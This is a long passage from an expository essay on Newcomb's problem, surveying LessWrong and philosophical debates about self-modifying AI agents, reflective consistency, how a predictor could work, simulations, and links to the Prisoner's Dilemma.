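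Yudkowsky's 2008 post is open to this objection, since he told readers to look at who has the money and never said which comparisons count. The objection is harder to make against his 2010 paper, where Gloria wins in an exact sense. No one gets a higher expected payoff on a decision-determined problem, if you score each agent by the outcome that goes with being the sort of person who makes that choice. One-boxing wins under this scoring. The causal theorist instead scores each act by what it would add, given what is already in the boxes, and two-boxing then wins by $1,000. Preferring one way of scoring to the other requires some further principle, which an appeal to winning can't supply.

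## Why a self-modifying AI would stop two-boxing

*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* also contains an argument that causal theorists can follow without changing how they evaluate acts. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent that could rewrite its own program before Omega examined it would turn itself into a one-boxer for purely causal reasons.

### From a promise to a rewrite

Both sides agree that if you can commit yourself to one-boxing before Omega examines you, you should. One reader of *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* illustrated this with two cases. In the first, before Omega makes its prediction, you choose a robot to open the boxes for you. Robot A opens only the box that may hold the million, and robot B opens both. Under both CDT and EDT, you should choose robot A. In the second, you wake up in a locked room with two boxes that Omega filled after scanning a stranger,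 and under either theory you should take both. The reader then put your future self in place of the robot and your past self in place of the stranger. On this view, doing well in Newcomb's problem means finding a way to make your future self take one box.

Replacing the stranger with your past self makes a difference, because your own habits, unlike a stranger's, are evidence about what you will do. This is why EDT one-boxes in the original problem. But the robot case doesn't depend on that difference, and it shows that a two-boxer has no objection to one-boxing machinery as long as it is in place early enough.

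People have few built-in ways to commit themselves in advance. One reader suggested betting a friend that you will one-box, winning $1 if you do and losing $1 million if you don't, so that the extra $1,000 is no longer worth taking. You could also drop the box containing the $1,000 down a well. An AI that can edit its own source code can delete the part that would make it take both boxes. Yudkowsky calls this "a cheap method of precommitment".

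Take an Omega who reads the AI's program after the edit and predicts with 99% accuracy. Whatever program the AI installs now will be a cause of the prediction, so the chance of finding the million depends causally on the edit:

- Install a one-boxing program: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Keep the two-boxing program: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

EDT assigns the same two expected payoffs to a player who is already standing in front of the boxes. A causal agent rejects them in that position, but it has to accept them when deciding whether to rewrite itself, because Omega has not yet made its prediction. Rewriting itself is worth $979,000 to the agent. The edit can be worthwhile even if the AI is unlikely ever to meet Omega. For example, if it uses a dollar's worth of computing and does no harm elsewhere, it is worth making whenever the chance of meeting Omega is above roughly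 one in a million.

The AI follows CDT when it modifies itself and is using a different decision theory by the time it reaches the boxes, so it never disobeys CDT. Yudkowsky says this requires the AI to consider in advance that it might face such a situation.

### From one case to all of them

An AI that expects to face Newcomb's problem could add one line to its program: if Omega sets out two boxes, take only the opaque one. That line wouldn't help if Omega offered a different game, or in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver in the desert predicts whether a stranded traveller would pay for a ride. Yudkowsky therefore considered an agent that expects to meet some Newcomblike problem but doesn't know which. It would have to give itself a disposition that does well on such problems in general, and he asked whether anyone could specify that disposition formally. He thought he had done so in his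 unpublished theory.

In the comments under the post, he said that an AI could change itself once and for all, rather than through separate edits, so that it would then do whatever its earlier self would have wished, even on problems that self had never thought about. He expected this to happen almost at once, and saw little point in designing an AI around CDT if the AI would abandon it within 50 milliseconds.

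Robin Hanson disagreed. As he had on Aaronson's blog in 2006, he saw an ordinary case of time-inconsistency, like wanting to commit to punishing people who hurt you but preferring to save the effort once they have. Yudkowsky answered that a self-modifying agent would edit out the later reluctance. Hanson replied that game theorists know time-inconsistency well and attribute it to the game, not to a failure to analyse the game properly, and he suggested that they might be right and Yudkowsky wrong. Yudkowsky said that he would eventually have to build an AI from his theory, and that an AI which foresaw a conflict with its future self would not leave the conflict in place for long. He asked whether economists had a standard account of what happens after that. Another comment in the thread called it "a fool's errand" to look for preferences that prevent every strategic conflict between one's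 own actions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Game theorists usually describe players who can't change their own future incentives and so have to plan around time-inconsistency. Yudkowsky asked what remains of that problem once a player can change those incentives almost effortlessly.

The forums call a decision procedure reflectively consistent if an agent using it sees no reason to replace it. CDT fails this test when the agent expects someone to predict its choices, because the agent can calculate, using CDT, that a different procedure would serve it better. This is a practical worry for someone about to switch on a self-modifying machine, because the machine will soon be running a different procedure from the one they studied. In July 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that CDT was "a wash" from the point of view of a theorist of self-modifying AI.

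In *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*, posted on 6 April 2009, Yudkowsky described his own view as reflectively consistent "without need of precommitment or similar dodges". His agents would see no need to change their source code for Newcomblike problems or to switch to a special procedure when they met one. They would one-box using their normal decision procedure, even when Omega caught them unprepared.

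This result was announced without a derivation, and a commenter asked why the view was so hard to summarise. In the commenter's own short version, an agent imagines the best commitment it could make in advance, covering every situation it might face, and whenever it has to act, it does what that commitment requires. An agent that always decides this way never has to make the commitment, so the word "commitment" can be dropped.

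Four months later, Wei Dai started from a similar idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to a string of data containing all its memories and observations. The algorithm's only task is to choose an output. His basic description of an agent therefore includes the ability to inspect itself, which in Yudkowsky's argument lets a causal agent abandon CDT.

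Another commenter doubted that people could be reflectively consistent at all. Suppose someone is about to copy you, once with probability 0.99 and twice with probability 0.01, and will then pick one of the resulting two or three people at random to choose between two options. Option A gives the chooser a pleasant experience and everyone else an unpleasant one. Option B does the reverse. If there are two of you, either option gives one pleasant and one unpleasant experience. If there are three, B gives two pleasant experiences and A only one. So beforehand you would like the chooser to pick B. Yet once you are the chooser, and care mostly about what happens to you, you will want A.

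Your preferences have changed in this example because "me" now means only one of several people. Nobody has made a mistake about causes. The short version acknowledges that it was not meant for human beings, and says that changing preferences would be unacceptable for an agent holding strictly to reflective consistency. Yudkowsky had made the same exception in 2008, when he limited his complaint about changes of mind to agents whose information and goals stay the same. Reflective consistency therefore constrains what an agent wants as well as how it decides, and a selfish agent that expects someone to copy it may be unable to satisfy it.

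### Predictions already made

Yudkowsky did not want to build a causal agent and leave it to rewrite itself, because he thought the rewrite would come out wrong. He concluded that a causal AI that started up on 11 July 2018 would modify itself to one-box, and generally behave as a nonclassical agent, on any problem that depended on a causal interaction with it after that date. It would continue to follow CDT on all other problems.

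The date matters because a causal agent counts only the effects of its edit. Suppose that it makes the edit at seven in the morning. If Omega reads the program at eight, the edit helps to determine what Omega sees. If Omega read the program at six, box B is already full or empty, and by the causal agent's reckoning an edit that makes it take one box just gives away $1,000. So it writes in an exception. The table shows the expected winnings of the program with the exception and of a plain one-boxing program, assuming that Omega is 99% accurate in both cases and that its earlier reading allowed it to foresee the edit:

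| | Omega reads the program after seven | Omega read the program before seven |
|---|---|---|
| One-box in every case | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box only if Omega reads the program after seven | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A causal agent will choose the program with the exception, even though that program never does better in the table. The agent doesn't use the figures in the right-hand column. It holds fixed its confidence that the million is already there, as it does with anything it can't influence, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

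In a later thread, one participant insisted that the agent had no motive for writing the exception. He argued that at seven o'clock the agent is choosing a program, not boxes, and that Omega, having examined it at 6:59, already knows which program it will choose. His opponent replied that an agent which reasoned "but Omega knows I will change my code" would not be a causal agent, and would have been one-boxing all along. They eventually found that they had added self-modification to CDT, which does not cover it in its usual form, in different ways. One had assumed that the old program dictates the new program's choices in detail, and the other had assumed that it doesn't.

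Suppose that the agent can only keep its old program or replace it with one that always takes one box, and let q be its probability that Omega has already read the old program. By causal reasoning, replacement loses $1,000 with probability q and gains $979,000 with probability 1 − q, so it is worthwhile unless q is above about 99.9%. An agent with only these two options would therefore nearly always become a thorough one-boxer, and would one-box even for an Omega who had read its code long before. If the program with the exception were also available, the same agent would choose it. Yudkowsky's claim about the exception is therefore correct for an agent that can write any program it likes, which is the kind he was worried about.

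Self-modification doesn't help a causal agent that has never thought about such problems if Omega surprises it with boxes that are already full or empty. One LessWrong reader wondered whether the agent might notice that becoming a one-boxer is correlated with higher payoffs, and become one on the spot. The reply was that the agent would expect the change to earn it more in every later Newcomb's problem, but not in the one it was facing.

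Tying everything to a date has stranger results. One observer might copy the AI's program just before the edit and work out from the copy exactly what the edited AI will do, while another might reach the same conclusions by watching the AI afterwards. The edited AI treats them differently, although they know the same things about it, because the edit causally affected only the second observer. "Bad decision theories don't necessarily self-repair correctly," Yudkowsky wrote in another exchange, where he worried about an alien AI that wanted to cooperate, or one that was trying to blackmail.

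In the same comment he warned that people who can't state a problem precisely, and rely on a very smart AI to solve it for them, may be about to make a terrible mistake. He had thought that way about morality himself in 1999. His opponent denied proposing this and replied that self-modification solves the problem as long as the causal agent moves first. The opponent said he had no idea whether or when Omega would show up. He also thought the rewriting was simple enough to check on toy examples with an AI that wasn't very smart.

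An old prediction doesn't always favour one-boxing, though. An engineering student on the forum described an Omega who pays according to whether you were a one-boxer a year ago. If an AI was a two-boxer then and has since rewritten itself, box B is empty, and taking only that box would leave it with nothing. The student thought that timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal to choose as if you were setting the output of a computation that you share with any prediction of you, would still recommend one-boxing. That doesn't follow, because the AI no longer shares the program that Omega examined. But the case does show that "always take one box" is too crude, and that a one-boxer needs a rule for identifying which past predictions are predictions of its present way of deciding. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky claimed only that a causal or evidential agent would choose to imitate a timeless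 one on a large class of problems if it had the option.

### A good disposition or a rational act

In August 2010 the philosopher Richard Chappell raised a different objection on LessWrong, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. He argued that a disposition can be desirable to have even if acting on it isn't rational. The self-modification argument shows that a one-boxing disposition is desirable, but not that one-boxing is rational when you are looking at the boxes.

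The philosopher Derek Parfit used threats to make this point. Someone known to ignore all threats will receive very few, so the disposition is useful. But if a careless attacker threatens him anyway, with a bomb that will kill them both unless he hands over a small sum, ignoring the threat will kill him. It is hard to call that choice rational just because the disposition had been useful until then.

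Self-modification is also a poor test of which choices are rational, because irrational choices can pass it. A causal agent that expected to meet the being who pays only alphabetical choosers would turn itself into an alphabetical chooser, but nobody thinks alphabetical order is a good guide to action.

One-boxers have an answer to the alphabetical case. A LessWrong commenter conceded that no commitment could be best in every possible universe, since some universe might punish any given way of thinking. But the commenter held that the question has a definite answer if the universe responds only to an agent's outputs. Yudkowsky called this condition decision-determined. It rules out the alphabetical being but not the bomb, because the attacker in that case responds, or tries to respond, to what his victim will do.

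Another reply, from a reader of the 2008 post, is that our minds mislead us into picturing two moments, one in which we decide and another in which we get to cheat. If we decide only once, the disposition and the act can't be evaluated separately. This argument works against a player who hopes to fool Omega by planning to take one box and then taking both. It is weaker against a committed two-boxer, who has no such plan.

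Yudkowsky gave the most ambitious answer in the 2008 thread. He argued that if A is the rational decision for an agent at one moment, B can't be the rational decision at another moment when the agent has exactly the same information and goals, any more than 2 + 2 can be 4 in Dallas and 3 in Minneapolis. But a causal theorist thinks the rational decision also depends on what the agent can still influence, which changes when Omega fills the boxes. So the comparison with arithmetic will persuade people who already think that causal position shouldn't matter, but probably not many others.

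In *Why one-box?*, a later LessWrong post written partly as a dialogue, a speaker sympathetic to one-boxing explains that a two-boxer can concede nearly everything. The two-boxer should agree that the rational theory to follow is one that takes one box in every Newcomb's problem where the prediction hasn't been made yet, and he can accept that one-boxers are the best type of agent when you disregard time.

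Chappell's objection therefore matters less for AI design than for philosophy. A programmer is choosing a disposition, whichever act she thinks is rational, so even a programmer who favors two-boxing will build her machine to take one box if she expects predictors to examine it. She would disagree with Yudkowsky about predictions made before she started work, as would the rewritten causal agent.

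### Would an AI meet such cases?

Some LessWrong readers questioned whether this mattered in practice. One later writer called Newcomb's problem an exceptional situation that artificially rewards using something other than CDT, and argued that a causal agent able to modify itself could handle most such situations. Another asked for examples likely to arise before humanity had already won or lost its encounter with advanced AI. Someone replied that Yudkowsky was probably thinking of a friendly AI meeting alien AIs, which could happen at any time in the remaining life of the universe. A third reader gave a superintelligent causal agent with the right goals an over 99% chance of turning out well, and asked why anyone would expect its decision theory to make the difference.

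Predicting what a program will do doesn't require a superintelligence like Omega. A commenter under the 2008 post imagined programming a deterministic AI to play the game. The programmer knows what it will do because he wrote it, and the AI knows that he knows. It still has to compare its options before it moves, just as a chess program does. Anyone who can run a copy of a program on the same inputs is in a similar position to the programmer.

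Another comment on *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* described two robot arms controlled by two computers that run the same function on the same data. The commenter saw nothing in the mathematics of CDT to stop you from treating this as one decision that moves both arms, as if a single computer controlled them, and blamed philosophers for assuming otherwise. Yudkowsky replied with a problem that an AI could face even with no other agents involved. He asked what would happen to a computation spread over so large a volume that light takes a noticeable time to cross it. Its parts could not wait for one another, and he asked whether they would start fighting if each treated the others' choices as fixed.

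One LessWrong commenter proposed a rule, M, for programs that can read one another's source code. M overrides everything else in a program and commits it to cooperating with any opponent whose code also contains M. Other agents can detect the rule, and an agent that reads it has a reason to add it to its own code. The commenter could see no downside to adding it, but he admitted that he still had no idea what Newcomb's problem had to do with the rule.

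M is worthwhile only because someone else can foresee what the program will do, and a one-boxing program does well for the same reason. Omega meets this condition by stipulation, but real programs might not. Another reader, going through Yudkowsky's paper, asked whether an AI could ever prove that it was running the code it showed you, and suspected that it couldn't.

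## What the predictor would have to be

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky doesn't explain how Omega makes its predictions. Some readers thought the puzzle had no answer until somebody did. On 5 April 2009 one of them, cousin_it (2009), in *Formalizing Newcomb's*, went through four ways in which Omega might work and drew a separate conclusion from each:

1. Omega reads your choice from the future through a time loop. Your choice then causes the contents of box B, so you should take one box.
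2. Omega runs a simulation of you and watches what it does. You can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation, so you should take one box.
3. Omega scans your brain and calculates your choice without simulating you. You could then build the same scanner, use it on yourself, find out what Omega predicted and do as you please.
4. Omega uses a scanner, but the universe has room for only one such being, so nobody can build another. cousin_it compared this Omega to God and thought it beyond mathematical modelling.

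Commenters in the thread came to call the scanning Omega the "terminating" Omega, because its calculation always ends with an answer. A simulating Omega's calculation might never end. If you tried to consult a copy of Omega before choosing, Omega would have to simulate you consulting a copy, which would have to simulate you doing the same, and so on forever.

Readers added other possibilities. Paul Crowley suggested that Omega might be a conjuror who moves the money after you choose, in which case you should obviously take one box. He thought anyone who met an apparent Omega in real life would conclude this. The philosopher Toby Ord imagined an Omega that fills box B at random and then destroys the world whenever the player's choice doesn't match. The survivors would have seen only correct predictions. Ord thought the right choice depended on the probability that this Omega fills box B, and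 he advised taking one box if that probability is one half.

Several people thought all this missed the point, because a player doesn't know Omega's method. The member brianm remarked that Omega might just have read your comments on Newcomb's problem. cousin_it answered that you should then weigh the possible methods by their plausibility, and that the answer was still one box because time loops and simulations seemed easier to imagine working than the other two. Vladimir Nesov thought the method shouldn't concern you as long as Omega is usually right.

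Whether you need to know how the predictor works depends on your decision theory. Under EDT you need to know only how well the prediction matches the choice. Under CDT you also need to know whether your act affects box B, which depends on the mechanism. It does if the predictor uses a time loop or a conjuring trick, but not if it scanned your brain an hour ago.

Even time travel is less settled among philosophers than the post suggests. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price argue that in some Newcomb cases involving time travel and foreknowledge, information about the future makes it rational to choose as EDT recommends. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that these cases have some intuitive appeal but neither argument is compelling.

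### Might you be the copy?

If Omega works by simulation, a causal reasoner can have a reason to take one box without any causation running backward in time. Suppose that Omega runs one simulation of you, and let s be your probability that you are the simulation. If you are, your choice causes Omega to fill box B or leave it empty, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to the original. If you are the original, Omega has already acted and taking one box costs you $1,000. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

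s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

This is positive whenever s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If you think you are equally likely to be either, the expected payoff from one-boxing is $499,500 higher.

Aaronson had published this solution on his blog three years earlier and argued that the predictor must be simulating you. He defined "you" as anything that is enough to predict your future behaviour. A player can base the choice on anything. In Aaronson's example, the player remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once scolded him over some candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that can foresee this must also be able to foresee his other thoughts. Aaronson called the task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would also solve a whole class of others.

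One of his readers hoped to do better by taking one box as the simulation so that the original could take both. Aaronson pointed out that the original is in the same state of mind, so it will do the same thing. The plan can work only if the two see something different. JGWeissman, commenting on LessWrong, imagined an Omega that flips a coin, shows you the result and shows your simulation the opposite. You could then take one box on heads and both on tails. If the real coin lands tails, the simulation sees heads and takes one box, and you collect $1,001,000. If it lands heads, the simulation takes both boxes and you get nothing. With a fair coin you would average $500,500, far less than the $1,000,000 you would get by always taking one box. The coin would have to land tails more than 99.9% of the time for the plan to pay more than that.

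The simulation argument also depends on what you care about. A reader called wolfgang asked what the simulated you would find in the box. Aaronson replied in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* that he had been assuming the simulation wants the original to get rich. On that assumption, it doesn't matter what the simulation finds or whether it vanishes as soon as it has chosen. But if each version of you wants only the money in front of it, the argument for one-boxing fails, because each gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, the simulation in simulated money and the original in real money.

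Aaronson noticed that he had made the opposite assumption elsewhere. In a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil is about to attack from his moon base when he learns that a perfect replica of him exists and will suffer unless it surrenders. If he cares about himself, he should worry that he is the replica and call off the attack. That reasoning assumes that each copy looks after itself, whereas the answer to Newcomb's problem assumes that both look after the original. Aaronson suggested that Newcomb's problem specifies only what the original wants, so it is reasonable to focus on that. This is a fair reading, but it means that a completely selfish causal agent could believe everything Aaronson says about copies and still take both boxes.

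The claim that Omega needs a full copy is weaker. Wolfgang objected that Omega has to forecast only which box you pick, which might require only a small part of your brain. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether you had read it and agreed. Aaronson replied that you could base your choice on any memory you liked. That is true, but most people don't, and someone who wants the million has good reason to be easy to predict.

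*Notes on Can you control the past* illustrates this with Omicron, Omega's little sister, who can't work out what you would draw but can easily work out whether you will one-box. She models at most the part of you that decides simple problems, not the whole person who can feel wind on their face. If you can feel the wind, you know that you aren't her model, so s is zero. Any reason to one-box against her has to come from the decision procedure you share with her model, and CDT doesn't count that as a reason.

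### Reading the prediction first

Yudkowsky commented under the post that he had always assumed Omega's computation terminates, and he saw little difficulty in building such an Omega for human players. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any method that correctly answers a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program, but Omega doesn't have to predict every possible program. People are also so attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem that their choices may be easy to foresee. In his view, you simulate a mind at a high level whenever you imagine what it would do.

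That leaves the scanner. If you could read Omega's prediction before choosing, you could follow any of four plans:

| What you do after reading the prediction | Predictions that would come true | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever it is | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever it is | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Do as predicted | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

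The top three rows show the winnings if Omega predicts correctly. Someone who builds a scanner to make an extra $1,000 will take both boxes whatever the reading. Omega can easily predict this, so box B will be empty. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who wanted to work out Omega's prediction first would do so in order to take both boxes. Only the contrarian in the bottom row makes a correct prediction impossible. To do so, he must be willing to take box B alone when he knows it is empty, which would leave him with no money, as cousin_it pointed out.

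The contrarian does prove that no scanner can be right about every player if players can consult it. The member orthonormal therefore proposed an Omega that doesn't offer the game to anyone it recognises as a contrarian. Another member, cousin_it, objected that this meant punishing people for how they think, which Omega isn't supposed to do. JGWeissman replied that a line of thought that ends in a paradox wouldn't win anything anyway. He also suggested that Omega could set a one-hour limit and treat anyone still thinking at the end of it as a two-boxer.

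A reader of Aaronson's blog tried to defeat the predictor with an even harder task. He would pick a random computer program, run it, and choose according to whether it ever stopped, which no general method can determine. But another reader pointed out that the predictor could assume that the program stops. The prediction would then be correct unless the program ran forever, in which case the player would never get to open a box.

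### Coins and second friends

A coin flip is a simpler way to make Omega wrong. Aaronson considered a player who takes one box with probability p, and a predictor that knows p and fills box B with the same probability. The player's expected winnings are:

p² × $1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The player does best with p = 1, which means always one-boxing. Deciding by a fair coin flip makes the predictor wrong half the time, but costs the player almost half a million dollars on average.

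The LessWrong post *Cheating Omega* relies on a different rule for filling box B. The player chooses by throwing quantum dice that give a 75% chance of one-boxing, and the post argues that Omega must predict the likelier act because it cannot foresee the throw. Box B is then always full, and the player gets the extra $1,000 a quarter of the time, for an average of $1,000,250. A commenter under *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* suggested odds of 51 to 49, which would raise the average to $1,000,490.

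Both sums are right if Omega predicts the likelier act. If it fills the box with probability p, as in Aaronson's version, the quantum dice are worth $750,250, and under Nozick's rule against random choices they are worth at most $250. A player who is unsure whether Omega follows the likelier act or matches the probability would gain $250 or lose $249,750 by throwing the dice instead of simply taking one box. The throw is worthwhile only if the player is more than 99.9% confident that Omega follows the likelier act.

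Weaker predictors seem easier to beat. Marion Ledwig remarked in a dissertation that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a great psychologist, because a friend who knows you well could predict your choice better than chance. cousin_it quoted this in the comments on *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* and proposed asking another friend who knows you equally well for a prediction and doing the opposite.

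One reply was that a player whose goal is to make Omega wrong is solving a different problem. Another was that a player can easily make Omega wrong by flipping a coin, but that getting an expected payoff above $1,000,000 is hard, and probably impossible if Omega is much smarter than the player. cousin_it explained that the trick was meant to suggest that the problem contradicts itself, not to make money.

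The trick makes no more money than plain two-boxing. If the friend who fills the boxes expects you to take one, you get $1,001,000 by taking both, without needing anyone else's forecast. The trick shows that the problem is contradictory only if the predictor has to be right about everyone. Nobody can guarantee to beat chance against a player who decides by flipping a fair coin. But Newcomb's problem requires only that the prediction be good evidence of what ordinary players do, and a friend's opinion can be good evidence even if some people would deliberately prove it wrong.

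### Two models of the same game

Wolpert and Benford first posted their paper in the same month, and they too thought the problem was incomplete. They said it lacked a probability model, and they claimed that a player needs no theory of causation or free will once the model is specified.

Let y be your choice and g the prediction. A full description of the game gives a probability for each combination of the two, and one can build it up in either of two ways. Wolpert and Benford assign them to two characters:

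- Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g given y) × P(y). Omega's skill fixes how the prediction depends on the choice, and you set the probability of each choice. If Omega is perfect, you get $1,000,000 by making one-boxing certain.
- Realist: P(y, g) = P(y given g) × P(g). Omega sets the probability of each prediction. You choose without knowing the prediction, so your probability of taking both boxes is the same whatever it was. Taking both then adds $1,000 in every case.

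Both characters maximise expected utility, and in Realist's game this agrees with the dominance principle. No single game can fit both models. Suppose, for example, that Omega is 90% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and that you decide by flipping a fair coin. The chance that you take both boxes is then 90% if Omega predicted two-boxing and 10% if it predicted one-boxing. Realist's game requires these two chances to be equal. Wolpert and Benford prove that for any such accuracy above one half, this is possible only if you are certain to take one box or certain to take both.

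They also call the perfect accuracy of the usual story a red herring. The two models do conflict at any accuracy above one half, but accuracy still matters to the player. With the usual payoffs, Fearful should take one box only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Wolpert and Benford's analysis fits a naive two-boxer who thinks his free will makes him unpredictable, but it fits causal decision theorists badly. They agree that their choice and the prediction are closely linked, and they argue for taking both boxes on causal grounds, which the analysis leaves out.

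Their model leaves out the order of events, which the causal theorist's answer depends on. They observe that nothing in their mathematics changes if Omega makes its "prediction" after your choice, or even by watching you choose. Realist then has to assume that he can hide his choice completely, which sounds much less plausible. But under CDT, if Omega fills the box after watching you choose, your act causes the contents and you should take one box.

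### Causation by another name

Some readers thought causation made the problem incoherent. In a LessWrong thread about Anna Salamon's analysis of counterfactuals, a commenter complained that we must assume the choice puts the money in the box, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to take only one box. Yet, the commenter objected, we aren't allowed to call this causation, because then causal decision theory (CDT) would also recommend taking one box. On this view, a machine that properly understood its situation would treat its choice as a cause, and CDT fails only because it has been given false inputs.

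Another commenter replied that the player's state of mind before the game causes both the prediction and the choice, so nobody has to assume that the choice causes anything. If blog posts have persuaded the player to take one box, they have also led Omega to predict it. The link is no more mysterious than the one between a falling barometer and a storm, which also have a common cause.

A common cause of the prediction and the choice seems enough to make Newcomb's problem consistent, but it doesn't show that you should take one box. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene is a common cause of smoking and cancer, and most people think you should smoke. A one-boxer still has to explain why a common cause that acts through your reasoning should be treated differently.

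Another commenter offered to play Omega in a tournament where contestants would submit a program and keep whatever it won. He was confident that nobody would submit a program that took both boxes. The objector answered that in such a tournament the program really does cause the organiser to put in the money. Both were right, but CDT and its rivals already agree about which program to choose before the prediction.

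The LessWrong post *Is Omega Impossible?* objects to the assumption that Omega is infallible. It compares this to being told that 2 + 2 = 5, from which one can prove anything. This may be a problem for some stories about Omega, but Wolpert and Benford note that Nozick required only high accuracy, specifically to keep backward causation out of the problem. Even infallibility is possible if the player is a deterministic program that Omega can run in advance.

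### Predictors in ordinary life

In the comments on the 2009 post, a reader called CannibalSmith asked where a solution would be useful in everyday life. Yudkowsky listed Parfit's hitchhiker, collisions between futuristic civilisations, AIs that know one another's source code, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. cousin_it objected that the hitchhiker was about precommitment, which economists had already analysed thoroughly, that Rice's theorem was an obstacle to AIs predicting each other, and that the Prisoner's Dilemma had no omniscient beings in it.

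In another LessWrong exchange, a sceptic argued that once Omega becomes merely your peer in the universe, no argument remains against taking both boxes. One reply was that Newcomb's problem dramatises a common kind of decision, in which people act on how they expect others to behave. Real cases have no Omega, but they also don't involve a strange choice between boxes, and people are much better at predicting one another in familiar situations. For readers who found Omega too implausible, someone invented James Omega, who tours the country with money from philosophy departments, watches each player for a day before filling the boxes, and has been right 300 times out of 300.

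The sceptic is mistaken about the expected-value argument, which doesn't need omniscience. But when the predictors are fallible humans, they and the players can adapt to each other, which the original puzzle leaves out. Aaronson imagined a world where everyone one-boxes. Predictors grow lazy and always put in the million, so players get more money by taking both boxes. Two-boxers then multiply until the predictors become careful again. He claimed that the proportion of two-boxers would settle somewhere between none and all, and left the calculation to his readers.

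Suppose that predictors misread one-boxers and two-boxers at the same rate, say 10%, and want only to be right. While fewer than 10% of people are two-boxers, most people who look like two-boxers are misread one-boxers. Predictors are then right most often if they give everyone the million, so two-boxing earns more. Once more than 10% are two-boxers, predictors are right more often if they trust their reading of each person, so one-boxing earns more. A population that starts with only one-boxers therefore settles at about 10% two-boxers.

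## The Prisoner's Dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker

Omega wants nothing from the player, but people who predict one another usually have a stake in the outcome. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Philosophers had linked the game to Newcomb's problem decades before LessWrong existed.

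### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), argued that the two puzzles differ only in their trappings, and gave the prisoners Newcomb's payoffs to prove it. You and I sit in separate rooms, each with $1,000 that we can take or leave. I also get $1,000,000 if and only if you leave your $1,000, and you get $1,000,000 if and only if I leave mine. Taking the $1,000 counts as defecting. My possible winnings are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, with your choice in place of Omega's prediction:

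| | You leave your $1,000 | You take your $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| I leave mine | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| I take mine | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither prisoner's choice affects the other's. But if the two think alike, each prisoner's choice is good evidence of the other's, and Omega could have predicted what one would do by watching someone like the other choose. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem.

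The likeness between us need not be strong. Let q be the probability that you choose as I do, whichever choice I make. Under EDT, I should leave my $1,000 if q is above 50.05%, the same accuracy that Omega needed, while under CDT I should take it whatever q is. Lewis called defecting "ratting" because he considered it rational. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects the equivalence, even in the version with two problems side by side.

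The conflict is sharpest when the players are exact copies. In an example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone, who don't care what happens to each other. They get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is the dominant act, so two causal reasoners will each serve five years, though they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

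### An opponent that only wants paperclips

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on 3 September 2008, Yudkowsky complained that the usual story about prisoners doesn't give readers a real dilemma. In that story, you and your accomplice each face a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off your sentence and adds two years to your accomplice's. If you alone testify, you go free and your accomplice serves three years. This is a dilemma only if you prefer that result to serving a year each, and many people don't, because they have some sympathy for the accomplice and some sense of fairness. Teachers tell students to pretend to be completely selfish. Yudkowsky thought people can't do this on request, just as jurors can't ignore how events turned out.

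One reader calculated how sympathy between the players changes the payoffs needed to create a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that, counting their sympathy for each other, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, and the outcome where only one defects is worth 5 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. If both players care twice as much about themselves as about each other, the defector has to receive 10 and the cooperator has to lose 5 to produce those values. If they care about each other as much as themselves, no payoffs can produce the dilemma, because the players will always agree about which outcome is better.

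Yudkowsky therefore chose an opponent nobody would sympathise with: a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In his scenario, four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which can use S to make paperclips. Each side gets one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it. The two sides have never met and will never meet again. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't bribe or threaten it with paperclips in ours, and it feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal.

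| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer cooperates | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips |
| Maximizer defects | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Here we really do prefer to defect while the other side cooperates, because that would save a billion more people than mutual cooperation and lose only two paperclips. Defecting also saves a billion more people if the maximizer defects. But the maximizer gains a paperclip by defecting whatever we do, and it cares as little about human deaths as we do about paperclips. If both sides follow this reasoning, a billion people die who would have lived if both had cooperated.

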